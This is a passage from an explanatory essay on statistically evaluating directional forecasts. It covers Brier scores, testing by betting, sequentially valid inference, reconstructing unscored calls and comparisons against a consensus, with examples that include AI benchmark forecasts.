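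Because every call carries the same 70%, the 95% interval for the hit rate, 49% to 94%, can be converted directly into an interval for the lead over the coin, −0.04 to 0.14. For probabilities that vary, *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives a quick upper limit on the standard deviation of the difference between two average Brier scores. The limit is the typical gap between the two forecasters' probabilities, divided by the square root of the number of questions. If their probabilities typically differ by 0.1, the limit for 100 independent questions is 0.01, and a lead should exceed twice that, 0.02, before anyone takes it seriously.

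### Scoring by betting

*The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (Shafer, 2019) proposes testing probabilities by betting against them with real or play money. The reference, such as a coin or the base rate, sets the odds. A bettor starts with 1 unit and divides it among the possible outcomes according to the probabilities the forecaster stated before the outcome.

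Take a call with a stated 70% against a coin. The bettor spends 0.7 of the capital on contracts for the called side and 0.3 on contracts for the other side. Each contract costs 0.5 and pays 1 if its side wins. A right call therefore multiplies the capital by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and a wrong one by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. In general,

factor = forecaster's probability of what happened / reference probability of what happened

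Eight hits and two misses against the coin give

1.4⁸ × 0.6² = 5.3

When the reference is a base rate of 70%, the nine "faster" calls leave the capital unchanged, because the forecaster and the reference assign the same probability and every factor is 1. On the "slower" call, the forecaster had given "faster" 30% and the reference had given it 70%, so the capital falls to 0.3/0.7 = 0.43. The bettor therefore loses more than half the stake, compared with a profit of 4.3 units against the coin.

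Shafer suggests that multiplying the money by 5 merits attention and that multiplying it by 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive. Vovk (2020), in *Comment on Glenn Shafer's "Testing by betting"*, cites an older rule of thumb from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, under which a p-value of 5% is roughly equivalent to a factor of 3.2, and 1% to a factor of 10. These are conventions, and a strict guarantee requires a larger factor. If the reference is right, the bets are fair and the expected capital stays at 1. The chance of ever reaching 20 is then at most one in 20, since otherwise a bettor could expect a profit from fair bets by stopping at 20. So 1 divided by the capital is a cautious p-value, which is 19% for a capital of 5.3.

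By the looser standard, the record is mild evidence against a coin flip, but that matters little here because nobody who knew the base rate would have used one. A figure below 1, such as 0.43, does not prove the reference right either, since the forecaster's probabilities may just have been a poor way to bet against it.

Shafer also recommends calculating beforehand what a bet could achieve. If the forecaster's 70% is exactly right, the logarithm of the capital grows by an average of 0.7 ln 1.4 + 0.3 ln 0.6 = 0.082 per call against a 50% forecast. At that rate, a starting capital of 1 reaches 2.3 after ten calls and 20 after about 36.

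### Looking at the record after every call

Ordinary p-values assume that the number of calls was fixed in advance, but people look at a record as it grows and may announce it when it looks good. In the earlier example, the forecaster's first eight calls were right and the last two wrong. Stopping after eight would give a p-value of 0.4% against coin-flipping, while waiting for all ten would give 5.5%. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, show in a simulation that commonly used tests with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% can have a real rate of up to 15% when the user may stop early.

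Betting avoids this problem, because no stopping rule can turn fair bets into a profitable game. The capital in this example peaked at 14.8 after eight calls and never reached 20. Selective forecasting causes no trouble either, because the capital stays the same when there is no call to bet on. Henzi and Ziegel require only that the reason for including a question be known at the time of the forecast. The disadvantage is lower statistical power, so real skill takes longer to detect.

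When calls resolve together, the bettor cannot reinvest the winnings from one in the next, so a safe method is to average the factors within each group and multiply only the averages. Suppose a forecaster had five hits in spring, three hits in summer and two misses in autumn, and made each quarter's calls after the previous quarter's had resolved. The capital against a coin is then 1.4 × 1.4 × 0.6 ≈ 1.2, instead of the 5.3 that comes from multiplying all ten factors.

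Beating the reference's odds is also easier than being more accurate than the reference. A coin's 50% has a better expected Brier score than the forecaster's 70% whenever the true chance of a hit is below 60%, the midpoint. Henzi and Ziegel's version of the bet therefore uses 60% as the reference, so a hit multiplies the capital by 0.7/0.6 and a miss by 0.3/0.4. The ten-call record then multiplies the capital by only 1.9. The evidence that the forecaster is more accurate than the coin is much weaker than the evidence that the coin's 50% is wrong.

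A large figure in this test shows only that the forecaster was more accurate on some questions. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) tests the more useful claim that one forecaster has been better on average so far. It computes an interval for the average difference in scores that stays valid however often you check it. In data on 25,165 baseball games between 2010 and 2019, it took roughly 10,000 games for the interval to clearly favour Las Vegas betting odds over the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight.

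A few games also reveal little about forecasting skill. Choe and Ramdas list forecasts for the seven games of the 2019 World Series, including those of an imaginary fan who gives the Washington Nationals at least a 60% chance every time. The fan's Brier score is 0.27, better than the 0.30 for both FiveThirtyEight and the betting odds, but worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50% in every game.

### Calls already published without probabilities

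Most existing records lack several of the items on the list above. A scorer can often reconstruct them:

1. Take the question pool from a source the forecaster didn't control, such as the full survey or index from which the calls came. If the right pool is debatable, score a narrow one and a wide one.
2. Recover the consensus on the date of each call from survey reports, price histories or archived web pages.
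3. Look up the outcomes of the uncalled questions and compare them with the called ones, as described earlier.
4. Where records are missing, calculate the result under the best and worst assumptions.

Suppose the forecaster said they made 12 calls, but the scorer can find only ten, eight of them right. The hit rate is then between 67% (8/12) and 83% (10/12). Suppose instead that the forecaster made only those ten calls, but the scorer can't recover the consensus for six of the 40 uncalled questions. If 22 of the other 34 outcomes were faster than the consensus, the base rate for the whole pool is between 62% and 74%. A forecaster with no skill who made nine "faster" calls and one "slower" call would then expect to get between 60% and 69% right. An 80% hit rate is above that range, but with only ten calls it could easily be luck.

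The probabilities are harder to recover. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* describes a method for scoring written forecasts that contain no numbers. Several readers estimate the probability that the text implies, and impartial judges decide what happened. The readers should not know the outcomes. If the call says only "faster", the readers have nothing to interpret, and the scorer can only try a range of probabilities.

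| Assumed probability for each call | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster's Brier score | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

All four scores are better than the coin's 0.25 and worse than the constant rule's 0.13. So the missing probabilities don't affect the ranking for this record, as long as the forecaster was about equally confident in every call.

Another approach needs no probabilities from the forecaster. *Gambling scores in earthquake prediction analysis* (2010) discusses scores that give more credit for a successful alarm when the event was less likely. For directional calls, the forecaster could stake one point on each call. If the called side has a reference probability of π, a right call wins (1 − π)/π points and a wrong one loses the point, so the expected gain without skill is zero. If "faster" has a 70% base rate, a right "faster" call earns 0.43 points and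 a right "slower" call would earn 2.33. The ten-call forecaster finishes with 8 × 0.43 − 2 = 1.4 points, and "always faster" with 2.9. The standard deviation from luck alone is about 2.5 points, so neither total is strong evidence of skill.

The odds must come from the reference, not from the competing forecasters. Earthquake researchers use a gambling score to rank several models against each other. Serafini and Naylor (2021) prove in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* that this score is improper in general. It can favour the wrong model, and the direction of the bias depends on which other models are in the comparison.

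Vague calls also create missing data. MathInvestor's *A sobering analysis of financial gurus' market forecasts* (2014) reports that the research firm CXO Advisory graded 6,582 stock-market forecasts by 68 experts. Their accuracy ranged from 20% to 72%, but CXO had left out forecasts that were too vague or complex to grade. An expert who was vague whenever they were unsure would have benefited, so a scorer should also report how many calls they excluded. Scores also depend on how forecasts are weighted. LeCompte's *Guru Re-grades* reports that other researchers later weighted the same 68 experts' forecasts by time horizon and specificity. This lowered the accuracy of 62% of the experts and moved them by an average of 4.6 places in the ranking.

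### Accuracy relative to the consensus

For readers who already have the consensus, the most useful score is usually the difference between the consensus's Brier score and the forecaster's on the same questions. A raw Brier score can mislead because questions differ in difficulty. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives an example with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips scores 0.125. Another who knows nothing about the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin flips scores about 0.10. The second score looks better, although the first forecaster did something more remarkable. Reporting the lead over the consensus separately for each type of question shows both achievements.

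Forecasters who answered different questions can be compared in pairs. *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, a study of COVID-19 forecasts, takes the ratio of two forecasters' average scores on the dates they share, then averages each forecaster's ratios across all opponents. Without this adjustment, a forecaster who was active mainly when cases were low would look better than one who covered the peaks. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) instead takes each system's score on a question and subtracts the average score of all systems that answered it. It also sorts questions into easy, medium and hard by how uncertain the systems' average forecast was. Because the sorting doesn't use the outcomes, it doesn't create the forecaster's dilemma.

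### Counting the margin

Some users care more about large surprises than small ones. Blaskowitz and Herwartz (2011), in *On economic evaluation of directional forecasts*, recommend measures that reflect both the direction and size of the actual movement. One such measure is the margin described earlier, which is negative for a wrong call.

Two forecasters with the same hit rate can have very different average margins. On the benchmarks scored in percentages in the AI Digest survey for 2025, results beat the median forecast by 20 points on Cybench, 12.6 on OSWorld and 0.7 on FrontierMath, but fell short by 7.1 on SWE-bench Verified. A forecaster who got every direction right except on FrontierMath would have a hit rate of 75% and an average margin of 9.8 points. One who was wrong only on Cybench would have the same hit rate but an average margin of 0.1 points.

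This score suits someone whose gains grow with the size of the surprise, such as an investor. The "always higher" strategy also does well on these four benchmarks, with an average margin of 6.6 points, so the score needs to be compared with the same baseline as a hit rate.

### Is profit the only test that counts?

Traders often argue that a forecast is good if it makes money. According to The Economics Network, Leitch and Tanner found in 1991 that the profitability of economic forecasts was more closely related to their directional accuracy than to conventional error measures. *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy* argues that evaluation should reflect the decision a forecast will inform, and links economic value to the Kuipers score, also called Peirce's skill score.

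But profit depends on the exchange as well as the forecast. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite an experiment in which six AI models traded with real money for 57 days. All six lost between 16% and 30.8% on Kalshi, while the average loss on Polymarket was 1.1%. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) finds similar problems when scoring election models by their trading returns. PredictIt's fees and limits on bet size held some prices below their $1 maximum, so profits on those contracts reflected the exchange's rules. In the 2024 Senate races, trading on FiveThirtyEight's forecasts earned 5 cents per dollar, the same as believing Polymarket's prices.

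A trader's profit can also rank forecasters in the wrong order. The forecaster described earlier, who says 90% when the price is 50% and the true chance is 60%, makes money despite being inaccurate. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compares this forecaster with one who says 45%. The 45% forecast is closer to the true chance, with an expected Brier score of 0.26 against 0.33, but it leads to a bet on the wrong side and a loss. A buyer who only wants to know which side of the price to take should therefore prefer the 90% forecaster, while the 45% forecaster is the better choice for someone who needs the probability itself, for example to decide how much insurance to buy.

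A forecaster can also lose money because of how they size their bets, even when their forecast is more accurate than the market's. Gu and colleagues construct a case with three possible outcomes in which the forecaster has a better Brier score than the market but loses an average of 28 cents per dollar if they divide their money according to their probabilities. They prove that buying contracts in proportion to the gap between forecast and price, as in their formula given earlier, makes an expected profit whenever the forecast has the better Brier score and the market has enough liquidity.

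Many AI questions offer nothing to trade, because the consensus is a survey median. Play-money bets at the saved consensus odds still work for these questions, and they avoid fees, thin markets and limits on bet size.

### Will experts refuse to give probabilities?

Some forecasters will be reluctant to give probabilities. *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, 2018) cites a study of Canadian intelligence analysts who were reluctant to use numbers. They found probabilities hard to calculate for uncertain events and worried that the numbers would mislead readers. A scoring system would do more harm than good if it drove away well-informed people.

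Forecasts given in words also lose information that numbers carry. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts into categories that match common expressions of likelihood, which consistently made them less accurate. Their result doesn't show how many experts would stop forecasting if they had to give numbers.

A reasonable compromise is to let experts choose from a few labels with published values, such as 55%, 70%, 85% and 95%. Rounding worsens the expected Brier score by the square of the rounding error, so someone who believes 75% and chooses 70% scores only 0.0025 worse on average. Pairing a direction with a probability has precedent. In *Performance evaluation of judgemental directional exchange rate predictions*, Pollock, Macaulay and colleagues proposed a set of measures for currency forecasts in this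 form.

Probabilities also protect the expert. Readers will count a plain "faster" as wrong if the outcome is slower, but an expert who says "faster, 70%" has told them to expect three misses in every ten such calls.
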